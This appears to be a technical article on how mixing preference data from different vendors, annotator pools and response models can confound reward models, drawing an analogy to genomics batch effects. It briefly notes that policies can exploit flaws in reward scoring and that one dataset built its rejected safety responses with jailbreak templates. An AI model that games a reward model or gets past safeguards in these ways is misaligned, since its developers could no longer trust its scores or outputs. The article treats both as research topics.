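# Source confounding in human preference data for reward models

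## How preference data from many sources becomes a reward model

A reward model gives a response to a prompt a single score. Developers train it to predict which responses people prefer, then use its scores to train language models. Each training example records which of two responses to the same prompt a person chose. These examples usually come from several groups of annotators, several labelling companies, several collections of prompts and many models. Each of these is a source. If one source is associated with a particular kind of winning response, the reward model can learn to recognise the source instead of the quality of the response. This problem is called source confounding.

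Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) divide into three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers written by people. They then collect comparisons between model outputs and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model. Comparisons are useful because it is hard to write down good tone or politeness as one correct answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

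### How a preference pair comes about

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label saying which response won. Datasets of such pairs differ widely in subject, size and collection procedure, as Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) point out in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. Liu, Shi and Sun take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many models. A user asks who the South African president is, and the model Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, warns that political positions change and recommends checking a recent source. GPT-4's answer wins. It is correct, but it is also longer, more cautious and from a different model, and it is impossible to tell from this pair alone which of these properties decided the label. Training depends on other pairs, in which the properties don't all belong to the same response, to separate their effects.

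NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), with 40,476 pairs, is one of the better documented human preference datasets. Its prompts come from ShareGPT and WildChat-1M, two collections of real conversations with ChatGPT. Seventeen language models wrote the responses, with two different models answering each prompt. Three to five annotators independently judged each pair on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. The team instructed them to put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and to lean slightly towards the shorter response if everything else was equal. For each pair, the team kept the three labels that agreed most, discarded the pair if those three were far apart, and otherwise averaged them. Pairs that averaged out to a tie stayed in the public release but were not used to train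 reward models.

Datasets also differ in who writes and judges the responses. In HH-RLHF, an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic, one family of models wrote both responses. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), Reddit users wrote the responses as comments, and other users' votes supply the label in place of hired annotators. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raises the open question of whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, since a flattering answer may appeal most to the person it addresses. Lambert also explains that developers who buy preference data agree on detailed instructions with a vendor, which then delivers the data in weekly batches, typically for about six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and buyers expect to discard more of the data from that period. Even pairs from a single contract can therefore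 differ depending on the week in which annotators made them.

### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The chance that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

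The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and the predicted chance that A wins is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Comparisons can therefore determine only the differences between scores, and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

Training adjusts the scores so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

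loss = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

If the annotator picked A in the example, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the annotator picked B, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and the gradient with respect to the gap between the two scores is almost three times as large. The formula has no term for where a pair came from, so a Reddit vote and a paid specialist's judgement are treated as if the same judge had made both.

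To produce the scores, developers replace a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number. In the simplest version, described by Liu, Shi and Sun, the language model turns each prompt and response into a long list of numerical features, and the score is a weighted sum of them. Fitting the weights is then logistic regression on the differences between the features of the preferred and rejected responses. Any feature that differs between the two responses and helps predict which was preferred can receive weight, including length, layout and the verbal habits of a particular model.

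Once trained, the reward model replaces the human judge. The language model is then usually trained to maximise its expected score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The penalty is used because a language model trained to raise its score can find and exploit flaws in the scoring. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, for example, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe a family of NVIDIA reasoning models from December 2025. They had the language model write eight responses to each prompt and scored all eight. They then subtracted the group's average from each score, divided by the group's spread, and made the above-average responses more likely. They did not use the penalty for drifting.

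This stage greatly changed their 8-billion-parameter "thinking" model, passing on the reward model's biases, both good and bad. Its score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of general response quality, rose from 71.7 to 89.9. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys exact formal instructions, fell from 66.3 to 45.5. The team attributes the drop partly to a reward model that gave more weight to qualities people like than to literal obedience.

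### Training on ratings

Some developers train on absolute ratings. An annotator scores one response, and the model learns to predict that score, for instance by minimising the squared error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) starts from helpfulness scores of 0 to 4 and harm severity levels of 0 to 3, and splits each scale in two to obtain a label for each individual response. Most teams prefer comparisons. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF Workflow* that people struggle to rate accurately on an absolute scale and find it easier to choose between two options.

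Differences between sources also affect training on ratings and training on comparisons differently, which follows from the formulas. Suppose a lenient group rates two responses 4 and 3, and a strict group rates the same two 3 and 2. A model trained on the ratings receives contradictory targets, while one trained on comparisons receives the same label twice. The constant difference in strictness cancels in a comparison, but a group's preference for long answers would not.

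Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, encountered a shift of the first sort. They were selecting training pairs by the scores of an existing reward model, which often scored responses from an 8-billion-parameter model above those from 70-billion-parameter models. They suspected a bias in the scoring, so they subtracted 0.1 from every score in one subset and 0.05 in another to make the ranking match their view of which models were stronger. They did not search for the best correction sizes.

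Many preference pairs begin as ratings. In the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 scores four responses to each prompt, and developers then pair higher-scoring responses with lower-scoring ones.

### The sources that one pair carries

A single preference pair has several sources at once:

- the prompt collection, such as ShareGPT
- the response origin, meaning the model or person that wrote a response (so a pair can have two)
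- the annotator pool, a group of people whom one organisation recruited, instructed and paid in the same way
- the vendor that managed those people
- the instructions they worked under
- the collection wave, such as the week of delivery

A source effect is any systematic difference between labels from different sources. It may be harmless, but it becomes source confounding when the source is correlated with certain prompts or responses, so that an analyst mistakes the source's effect for the effect of response quality.

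A confounder is a factor that varies with a supposed cause and itself influences the outcome. Suppose a café serves a new coffee at weekends and the old one on weekdays, and customers rate the new coffee higher. The beans may be better, or people may be in a better mood at weekends, so the day of the week is a confounder. Collecting more ratings on the same schedule won't show which explanation is right, because nobody drinks the new coffee on a weekday. In genomics, a batch effect is a systematic difference between groups of samples caused by how laboratories processed them rather than by biology.

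### Pooling is the normal case

Developers have mixed preference datasets for years. Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2, its 2023 language model, on about 1.5 million public comparisons and 1.4 million of its own, according to Liu, Zeng and colleagues. In 2024 Dong, Xiong and colleagues published the data behind what became known as Preference 700K, which other teams reused widely. *OpenGenAlign* (2025) lists the mixture's eight component datasets. The table combines that list with the statistics Dong and colleagues report for each dataset.

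| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Who judged | Pairs | Average length of winner / loser, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Language models | GPT-4 | 340,025 | 280 / 211 |
| UltraInteract | Language models | GPT-4 | 161,927 | 397 / 417 |
| HH-RLHF | Language models | People | 115,396 | 82 / 74 |
| SHP | Reddit users | Reddit users | 93,301 | 174 / 89 |
| HelpSteer | Language models | People | 37,131 | 116 / 89 |
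| PKU-SafeRLHF | Language models | People | 26,874 | 70 / 75 |
| Distilabel-Capybara | Language models | GPT-4 | 14,811 | 348 / 402 |
| Distilabel-Orca | Language models | GPT-4 | 6,926 | 165 / 261 |

The counts add up to about 796,000, so the name is only approximate. People judged only about a third of the pairs, and UltraFeedback alone supplies 43%. In SHP, winning responses are on average twice as long as losing ones, whereas in Distilabel-Orca, losing responses are on average more than 50% longer. A rule that favors longer responses would therefore do well on SHP and badly on Distilabel-Orca. However, these averages do not show that length decided any judgement.

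Later reward models also use mixtures, though smaller and more selective ones. The reward model for Nemotron-Cascade was trained on 82,000 pairs. Wang, Lee and colleagues took about 10,000 from HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, and 36,000 from HelpSteer3 after removing ties. They generated the remaining 36,000 or so themselves, using a stronger model for the bad responses and a weaker one for the good. The feedback stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) combines HelpSteer3, synthetic safety data, and votes from Arena, a public site where users compare models.

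The way safety data of this kind is built can tie a response's origin to its label. For harmful prompts in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the developers produced some of the losing responses with jailbreak templates (wordings that trick a model past its safeguards) and the winning responses another way. For harmless prompts, they produced the losing responses with templates that make a model refuse.

Two studies from autumn 2026 also combine preference data from several sources. *RightDiff* (2026) pools about 109,000 pairs from four public sources, one of which, the Skywork collection, is itself a mixture of seven datasets. It uses 50,000 of these pairs for a first round of fine-tuning and 5,000 for reinforcement learning. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) deliberately mixes sources to test ways of weighting them: 155,577 human comparisons from Arena, 10,000 examples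 Arena had flagged as bot activity or manipulation, and labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash on the same pairs the humans had judged.

### When vendor and language coincide

Outsiders can seldom check how sources correlate with other features of the data in a mixture. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. HelpSteer3-Preference is better documented than most preference datasets, and its four subsets went to different vendors.

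| Subset | Pairs | Vendor | Prompt collection | Special requirement for annotators | Where labels cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | Scale AI | WildChat-1M | None | "Better", in either direction |
| STEM | 4,918 | Scale AI | WildChat-1M | Relevant degree | "Better", in either direction |
| Code | 8,857 | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Software engineering experience | "Better", in either direction |
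| Multilingual | 8,063 | Translated | ShareGPT | Fluency in the language | Near a tie |

Scale AI managed the annotators for all the English-language work, and another company, Translated, managed those for the 13 other languages. The annotators' locations and instructions also differed between the two companies. In the United States worked 57% of the General annotators and 6% of the Multilingual ones, and only the Multilingual annotators had specific instructions to penalise answers in the wrong language.

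The labels change there too. Wang, Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, openly or not, to state stronger preferences, while Translated's annotators hedged more. Or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the competing responses differed less. They support the second explanation by noting that HelpSteer2, which also used ShareGPT prompts, has labels that cluster near a tie.

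The Code subset comes closest to a test. Its prompts came from ShareGPT and its labels from Scale AI, and the labels resemble those in Scale AI's other subsets. This is only weak evidence that the prompt collection isn't the whole explanation, because ShareGPT's coding questions may be harder than its multilingual ones. Each subset went to a single vendor, so the dataset has no pairs that both vendors judged, and the labels alone cannot separate a vendor's habits from the effect of language.

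## Batch effects in genomics

For two decades, geneticists have faced the same difficulty that vendor and language pose in HelpSteer3-Preference. Their laboratories process samples in batches, which sometimes coincide with the groups of patients or populations that a study compares.

### What a gene-expression experiment measures

A gene-expression experiment measures how active each gene is in a sample of cells. An active gene produces messenger RNA, a working copy of its instructions, so the amount of messenger RNA indicates how active the gene is. Before sequencing became cheap, most laboratories measured messenger RNA with microarrays, small chips with probes for thousands of genes. Technicians label the genetic material from a sample, let it bind to the matching probes, wash and stain the chip, and scan it. A brighter spot indicates more messenger RNA from the gene that the probe matches.

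The brightness can also vary with the technician, the lot of reagents or chips, the room temperature and even the ozone in the air. Laboratories can rarely hold all of this constant, because their equipment limits how many samples they can process together. *Randomization in Laboratory Procedure Is Key to Obtaining Reproducible Microarray Results*, which compares several centres, mentions a washing and staining station that takes only four samples at a time. One centre put two groups of samples on chips on one day and two other groups on another day. Any difference it found between the first two groups and the last two could therefore have come from the day.

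### Definitions

In an influential 2010 review, Jeffrey Leek and colleagues defined batch effects as subgroups of measurements that show "qualitatively different behaviour across conditions" and are unrelated to the scientific variables in a study. "Unrelated" here has to refer to the cause of the difference. A change of reagent has nothing to do with cancer, but if a laboratory changes reagents just as it moves from healthy samples to tumours, reagent and disease will be correlated in the data.

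Definitions of batch effects vary. Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, quote a consensus definition: systematic technical differences between batches that are unrelated to biological variation. They object that this gives little guidance on detecting or reducing such differences, and instead define a batch effect as a causal effect of the batch on the measurement. In brain imaging, their field, that is the difference between a person's scan at one site and the scan another site would have produced. *Assessing and mitigating batch effects in large-scale omics studies* describes batch effects as technical variation unrelated to the study's objectives, so what counts as one depends partly on the study's purpose.

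The problem is older than genomics. In 1972 W. J. Youden compared different laboratories' published estimates of physical constants, including the astronomical unit, which is roughly the distance from the Earth to the Sun. *Batch Effects*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that the estimates differed by more than their stated margins of error could account for. Each laboratory based its margin on the scatter of its own measurements, and an error shared by all of those measurements does not increase their scatter.

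### A survey of nine datasets

Leek's team examined nine public datasets. For each one, they chose either the processing date or the processing group as a proxy for the batch and counted how many measured features, such as genes, had a statistically significant association with it. Where they could, they also calculated how closely the proxy followed the biological outcome under study, from 0% (no relation) to 100% (complete confounding).

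| Dataset | Proxy for batch | Features associated with proxy | Proxy tied to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression, bladder cancer | Date | 50.5% | 29.7% |
| Gene expression, ethnic groups | Date | 73.7% | 77.6% |
| Blood proteins, ovarian cancer | Processing group | 51.7% | 100% |
| Gene copy number, several populations | Date | 99.5% | 29.2% |
| Gene copy number, bipolar disorder | Date | 83.8% | 12.2% |
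| Gene expression, ovarian cancer (Affymetrix chips) | Processing group | 83.8% | Not available |
| Gene expression, ovarian cancer (Agilent chips) | Date | 62.8% | Not available |
| DNA methylation, ovarian cancer | Processing group | 78.6% | Not available |
| DNA sequencing, 1000 Genomes Project | Date | 32.1% | 24.2% |

Every dataset had batch effects, and in eight of the nine they affected more than half of the features. Of the six datasets with a recorded outcome, one was completely confounded, another was heavily confounded, and the other four scored between 12% and 30%. The two worst cases are among the first three datasets in the table, which the team had included because earlier publications reported batch effects in them. The survey is therefore good evidence that batch effects are common, but it can't be used to estimate how often they are badly confounded.

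The blood-protein study claimed to distinguish ovarian cancer from other conditions by patterns of proteins in the blood, and a diagnostic test followed. Critics then showed that disease status was tied to the day the laboratory ran the samples, and the US Food and Drug Administration blocked the test pending further validation. In the survey, 51.7% of this study's features were associated with the processing group, and the same percentage with the disease. The figures match because processing group and disease status were completely confounded, so both calculations divide the samples in the same way.

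A recorded date is also only a proxy for whatever changed in the laboratory. In the sequencing data, 32% of features were associated with the date, but up to 73% were associated with one of the strongest patterns in the data as a whole. Only 17% were associated with the outcome, so biology could not explain that pattern, and some other factor that nobody recorded must have varied.

### The study of ethnic groups

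The second dataset in the table comes from a 2007 paper by Richard Spielman, Vivian Cheung and colleagues. They compared gene expression between cell lines from people of European ancestry and cell lines from Chinese and Japanese people. They tested 4,197 genes and reported that expression of 1,097, or about 26%, differed between the groups. For the genes with the strongest evidence of nearby genetic control, they attributed the difference largely to how common certain genetic variants were in each group.

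In *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations* (2007), Akey, Biswas and colleagues reanalysed the data. The original paper had used a very strict threshold for each gene, so they first estimated how many genes differed in total. If no genes differed, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an excess of small p-values gives a minimum for the share of genes that do differ, which they estimated at 78%. They thought this implausible, because the same method had given about 17% in an earlier comparison of people with European and African ancestry. That study was smaller, but when they repeatedly drew samples of the same size from the larger dataset, the estimate still averaged 43%.

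They then checked the processing dates in the header of each raw data file. The laboratory had processed most of the European arrays in 2003 and 2004 and all the Asian ones in 2005 and 2006. *Confounding*, another chapter of the online textbook, tabulates the arrays in the public deposit, which also includes European arrays from 2002 and a group labelled HAN.

| Year | European | Asian | HAN |
|---|---|---|---|
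| 2002 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| 2003 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| 2004 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 2005 | 3 | 80 | 0 |
| 2006 | 0 | 2 | 24 |

Only 2005 has both European and Asian arrays, and only three of them are European.

Akey and colleagues ran three more tests. When they compared the arrays by year and ignored ancestry, at least 94% of genes differed. When they compared the populations while controlling for year, the estimated share of genes that differed fell from 78% to 0%. When they compared years within the European group alone, 79% of genes differed.

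Year and population were so nearly the same variable that controlling for one removed the other, so the 0% result would have been close to zero whether or not the populations really differed. The 79% is more informative because everyone in that comparison had European ancestry, yet the year alone produced a difference as widespread as the one between populations. Akey and colleagues concluded that the data were not enough to attribute the reported differences to biology, not that all of them were false.

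The original paper said the team had randomised the growing and processing of the cell lines by population to prevent this. In a reply printed alongside the letter, Spielman and Cheung conceded that, because of the dates, "this was not actually done". They defended their findings on other grounds, including a published study by another group that they said confirmed them.

Both later joined a study with a better design. Price, Patterson and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of cis and trans Genetic Ancestry on Gene Expression*, studied African Americans, who vary in their proportion of European ancestry but belong to one population. According to the abstract, quoted in Discover's *Gene expression, African Americans & Europeans*, the results validated differences in expression between European and African populations. The results did not settle the comparison of Europeans and Asians.

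### Lessons for preference data

Applying these lessons to reward models is reasoning by analogy, because the genomics results, though established, do not come from experiments on preference data.

Normalisation does not remove batch effects. Laboratories routinely adjust each sample's readings so that samples are comparable overall, and one common method forces every sample to have the same distribution of values. Leek's team applied this method to the healthy samples from the bladder cancer study, and the samples still clustered perfectly by processing date. Batch effects raise the readings for some genes and lower them for others, so they can remain even when the overall distributions match. A developer who rescaled every vendor's ratings to the same average and spread would probably have the same problem, because one vendor's annotators might still favour long answers and another's short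 ones.

A batch effect does much more damage when it is tied to the outcome. If each batch contains a fair mixture of the groups under comparison, the effect mostly adds noise and makes real differences harder to find. Taylor, Chhetri and colleagues (2024), in *Sources of gene expression variation in a globally diverse human cohort*, measured expression in cell lines from 731 people in 26 populations. They needed 17 batches, but they spread the populations across them, and could then remove the batch differences statistically. On average, population explained 8.4% of the variation in a gene's expression. (This is a share of variation, so it isn't comparable with the shares of genes in the 2007 dispute.)

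When batch and group coincide, a researcher who follows up the genes with the largest differences may mostly pick false positives, because batch differences are typically larger than real ones (*Risk-conscious correction of batch effects*). Such designs still occur. *Removal of unwanted variation in pseudobulk analysis of single-cell RNA sequencing data* analyses a comparison of lupus patients with healthy people in which two of the processing cohorts contained only healthy people.

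More samples of the same kind do not help. The textbook chapter writes measurement j from laboratory i as

Y_ij = μ + γ_i + ε_ij,

where μ is the true value, γ_i is the laboratory's own bias and ε_ij is random error. Suppose the true value is 10, the bias is 2 and the random error has a standard deviation of 4. The average of 16 measurements will be about 12, with a standard error of 1. With 1,600 measurements it will still be about 12, and the standard error will be 0.1. The laboratory has become more certain of the wrong number. More laboratories do help, provided that their biases roughly cancel out. When *Batch Effects* treats each reported estimate of the astronomical unit as a single observation, the resulting interval, 92.87 to 92.99 million miles, includes the modern value. In the same way, another 100,000 labels from one vendor would pin down the combined effect of response quality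 and that vendor's habits, without separating them.

Confounding also doesn't prove a result wrong. *Is it species or is it batch?* (Irizarry, 2015) describes two studies that reached the same surprising conclusion, that a human tissue resembles other human tissues more than it resembles the same tissue in a mouse. The first, from 2005, used different arrays for the two species, and later work found that the arrays had caused the apparent pattern. The second used sequencing, and critics discovered that its human and mouse samples had been run on different instruments or in different lanes of the same instrument. After a standard correction, the samples grouped by tissue, but the correction would also have removed a real species difference. One of the original researchers then ran a small version of the experiment without the confounding, and the new data confirmed the original result.

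### Where the analogy strains

The analogy is closest in how people assemble the data. Vendors deliver labels in waves, much as laboratories process samples in batches. Like a sample's processing date, the vendor's name is a proxy, and it may stand for the training, pay or interface that changed the labels. If a source coincides with a kind of response, the statistical problem is also the same as in genomics.

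A microarray yields thousands of readings for each sample, whereas a preference pair has one label, or a handful if several people judged it. In microarray data, a batch effect shows up as many genes shifting together. Leek's team considered batch effects difficult or impossible to detect in experiments that measure only a few things. The text of the responses in a preference pair is rich in detail, but it doesn't show how people judged them. Methods that look for a shared shift across thousands of readings therefore need a substitute for those readings before anyone can use them on preference labels.

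The simplest batch effect, in which a laboratory reads every sample too high, has no direct counterpart in preference data, because a source that is uniformly stricter lowers both responses in a comparison equally. Sources of preference data can also shape the items being judged. The Reddit users behind SHP both wrote the responses and voted on them, whereas a blood sample exists before a laboratory assigns it to a batch.

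The main difference between gene expression data and preference data is that a gene has a true level of expression in a given sample. The amount of messenger RNA in a tube doesn't depend on which machine measures it, so when two laboratories disagree about the same tube, at least one of them is wrong. Two annotator pools can disagree about the same pair of responses without either making a mistake, because their preferences may be what the developer wants to measure. If the annotators at Translated chose milder labels because of how the company trained them, a developer might reasonably correct for it. But if speakers of those 13 languages really did find the two responses closer in quality, the same correction would remove the preferences they were hired to report.

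## How a source can enter the learned reward

An annotator pool's habits, whether mistakes or real preferences, can affect a reward model trained on comparisons only by changing how often one response beats another. The model therefore cannot learn that vendor A's prompts deserve higher scores from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. It can still learn a source's favourite writer, tastes, carelessness and instructions.

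### A bonus for a whole prompt cancels

Let x be a prompt, and let y and y' be two responses to it. Write a(x) for a bonus that depends only on the prompt, such as 5 points for every prompt from vendor A and 0 for every other prompt. Adding the bonus to the score r gives a new score, r*(x, y) = r(x, y) + a(x). The difference between the two responses is then

r*(x, y) − r*(x, y') = r(x, y) + a(x) − r(x, y') − a(x) = r(x, y) − r(x, y').

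The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding the same bonus to both scores changes neither the probability of any label nor the loss. The bonus can be one constant for all prompts, or it can vary arbitrarily from prompt to prompt. This is a standard result, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states it as a proposition.

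Trained reward models score responses to some prompts higher than responses to others, but the comparisons do not determine these levels. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much of the variation in scores lay between prompts. On prompts from HelpSteer2, the share was 45% to 64% for three reward models trained on pairwise preferences and about zero for human ratings of the same responses. Such levels can arise as a by-product of learning to reward a feature such as detail. If both responses to a prompt are detailed, the model will give both high scores, although no annotator compared them with responses to another prompt.

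### The best policy stays the same

The policy is the language model that developers train against the reward model. A penalty of strength β keeps it close to the starting model, or reference model. Adding a(x) to the reward raises every policy's expected score on prompt x by a(x), so it cannot change how policies rank.

The formula for the best policy gives the same result. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way of training on preferences without a separate reward model, writes it as

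π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the reference model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For every response, the bonus multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(a(x) / β), so the factor cancels. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two responses, their scores are 2.0 and 1.0, and β is 1. The best policy writes the first with probability 73%, and the probability is the same if the scores are 7.0 and 6.0.

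Training only approximates this optimum, and large prompt bonuses can make it less stable. *Direct Preference Optimization* warns that the updates can become very noisy unless training subtracts a suitable baseline for each prompt. The method in Nemotron-Cascade subtracts the average score of eight responses to the same prompt, which removes the bonus exactly because the average includes it. The argument also assumes that the policy doesn't influence which prompts it receives. In a long conversation, the policy's replies influence the user's next message, so a bonus for certain messages could change what the policy learns to write.

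### Where the bonus does matter

According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), data may leave several reward functions equally possible, but this is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the intended use. This condition is met when a reward model is used to choose the best of several responses to one prompt, but not in several other common uses.

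Training on absolute ratings fails because the squared error depends on the level of the scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the loss for one prompt into the error in the differences between responses and the squared gap between the average score and the average rating. The second part trains the model to match the raters' average. If vendor A's annotators rate everything a point too high, the model can learn to add a point to its scores for any prompt that resembles vendor A's.

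Some developers train on both ratings and comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that a model trained first on ratings and then on comparisons scored 93.7 on the benchmark RewardBench, against 92.7 for a model trained on comparisons alone. A vendor bonus learned from the ratings could survive the second stage, because it cancels in the comparisons and training on them does not directly penalize it. This is a derived result that the benchmark scores do not test.

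A developer who filters a dataset by keeping the highest-scoring 30% of responses to many prompts is also comparing scores across prompts, so a bonus for one vendor's prompts would bring in more of that vendor's data. To test how much prompt levels matter here, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without the part of the loss that fits each prompt's average rating. Without that part, the larger model ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better, with 76.1% accuracy against 75.3%, but the responses it selected across prompts were worse by 0.118 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

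They also took six existing reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This didn't change any ranking within a prompt, but it changed 23% to 50% of the responses selected, and the average helpfulness of those selected fell for all six models. Some of the score differences between prompts therefore reflected real differences in quality, and a developer who removed them all to get rid of a vendor bonus would lose that information too. A fixed cut-off is just as sensitive to the overall level of the scores. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of responses in one part of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2, although the two datasets also differ in who wrote and rated the responses.

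The bonus no longer cancels if annotators compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) recommends such comparisons because the two responses will usually differ more in quality, which makes them easier to judge. The difference in scores then includes a(x) − a(x'), where x' is the other prompt, and this is zero only if both prompts have the same bonus. So a tendency to favour one vendor's subject matter, which has no effect when both responses answer the same prompt, would enter the learned reward.

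Nonlinear transformations of the score also cause problems, because their effect depends on the score's level, which is arbitrary. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) transforms scores so that improving an already good response adds less reward than improving a poor one. To remove the arbitrary level, the method first subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt.

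### What does not cancel

The bonus cancels only if it is the same for both responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, argue that a prompt rarely affects both responses equally. For instance, people want a summary to be more concise than a short story, so the value of conciseness depends on the type of task.

Sun and colleagues describe an annotator as adding a personal bias to the value of each response and choosing the response with the higher total. The Bradley–Terry model follows if the differences between these biases are independent draws from a logistic distribution centred on zero. Annotators who share a vendor's training or instructions may also share a bias, which then doesn't average out across annotators.

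It is easiest to write this in log-odds. The log-odds of a choice are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. They are 0 for an even chance and positive for anything more likely, and in the Bradley–Terry model they equal the difference between the two scores. Let q(x, y) be the quality that the developer wants to measure, and let g_s(x, y) be the bias that annotators in source s share. For labels from that source,

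log-odds that y beats y' = q(x, y) − q(x, y') + g_s(x, y) − g_s(x, y').

If g_s is equal for both responses, it cancels. Otherwise it affects the labels, and the reward model can learn it. The four mechanisms below are derived from this formula or from slightly modified versions of it, and experiments support some of the steps in these derivations.

### Response origin

Suppose one model wrote a response in many of the pairs, and its responses usually won because they were better. Any recognisable habit of that model, such as a stock opening or frequent bullet points, also predicts winning. The reward model can lower its loss by rewarding either the quality or the habit, and the habit may be easier to detect. If it rewards the habit, it will overrate poor answers that have it and underrate good answers that lack it.

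A reward model can learn to reward a source's habits only from pairs whose responses come from different sources. If the same model wrote both responses, a habit that appears in all its responses cancels out of the reward difference, as does a bonus that depends only on the prompt. HH-RLHF, whose responses came from one family of models, therefore gives a reward model less opportunity to learn such habits than HelpSteer3-Preference, in which two different models answered each prompt. In the pairs that the Nemotron-Cascade team generated, a weaker model wrote the good responses, so a reward model trained only on those pairs could learn to reward that model's style.

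Responses contain clues to their source. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained classifiers to identify which of three collections a conversation came from. Accuracy was 72.5% with the assistant's replies hidden and 94.2% with them visible, compared with 33% for guessing. The collections recorded different assistant models, which probably explains part of the improvement.

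A reward model can also apply what it learns too widely. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that if many winning responses are polite or very detailed, Bradley–Terry training may increase the weight of those features for all prompts, including those where they are irrelevant. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) starts from the same observation, that surface cues predict the chosen response in the training data.

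The size of the training updates might make source confounding worse. According to *When Distance Distracts* (2025), a pair influences training more if the reward model represents its two responses very differently. Two models' answers probably differ more than two answers from one model, so pairs of mixed origin could influence training disproportionately, though this inference is a conjecture.

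### Source-specific taste

Let f(y) be a measurable property of a response, such as its length, and let b_s be the value that source s places on it. The source then adds

b_s · (f(y) − f(y'))

to the log-odds. This cancels only if the two responses have the same amount of the property. A positive b_s for length means that the source favours longer answers even at equal quality.

Instructions to annotators can create a preference for a feature such as length. HelpSteer3-Preference told its annotators to lean towards the shorter response if everything else was equal, while the Reddit users who voted on SHP's comments had no such instruction. b_s could therefore have opposite signs in the two sources. The simplest reward model has only one weight for length, which would have to be a compromise between the two values.

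### Source-specific noise

Some annotators are more careful than others. Sun and colleagues represent this by multiplying the difference in quality by the annotator's ability. Writing k_s for the ability of source s, the log-odds become

k_s · (q(x, y) − q(x, y')).

At k_s = 0 the labels are random, and at very high values they are almost always right. If the difference in quality is 2, labels from a source with k_s = 1 favour the better response 88% of the time, and labels from one with k_s = 0.5 do so 73% of the time. Both sources favour the better response more often than not, but this does not by itself show that the difference between them is harmless.

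Carelessness can distort the learned reward if careless annotators judge a different kind of pair than careful ones. Suppose that correctness and tone matter equally. A careful pool with k_s = 1 judges pairs that differ only in correctness, and a careless pool with k_s = 0.5 judges pairs that differ only in tone. The reward model learns a weight of 1 for correctness and 0.5 for tone, even though neither pool is biased against good tone. If a response is better than its rival by 1 in tone and worse by 0.7 in correctness, it should score 0.3 higher, but the reward model scores it 0.2 lower.

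Noise also affects how strongly the reward model influences the policy. The best policy depends on r(x, y) / β, so halving all the score differences has the same effect as doubling β, and the policy stays closer to the reference model. If the reward model has learned smaller differences for one source's prompts, the policy will improve less on prompts like those. Dividing each prompt's scores by their spread, as in Nemotron-Cascade, would undo a rescaling that affected all the responses to that prompt equally.

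Careless annotation is hard to distinguish from difficult pairs. Sun and colleagues calculate how often annotators pick the better of two responses whose qualities are random draws from a bell curve. The result depends only on the annotators' ability multiplied by the spread of the qualities. If this product is 1, about 67% of the labels are right, and doubling either the ability or the spread raises that to about 78%. The mild labels in HelpSteer3-Preference's Multilingual subset could likewise reflect careless annotation or difficult pairs.

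### Different instructions or objectives

Sources may also measure different things, in which case each source has its own quality function q_s instead of a shared q. In HH-RLHF, one part of the data records which response is more helpful and the other records which is less harmful. The prompts differ too, because annotators judging helpfulness asked for assistance, while those judging harmlessness tried to provoke bad behaviour. A detailed answer to a dangerous question could be preferred for helpfulness but rejected for harmlessness.

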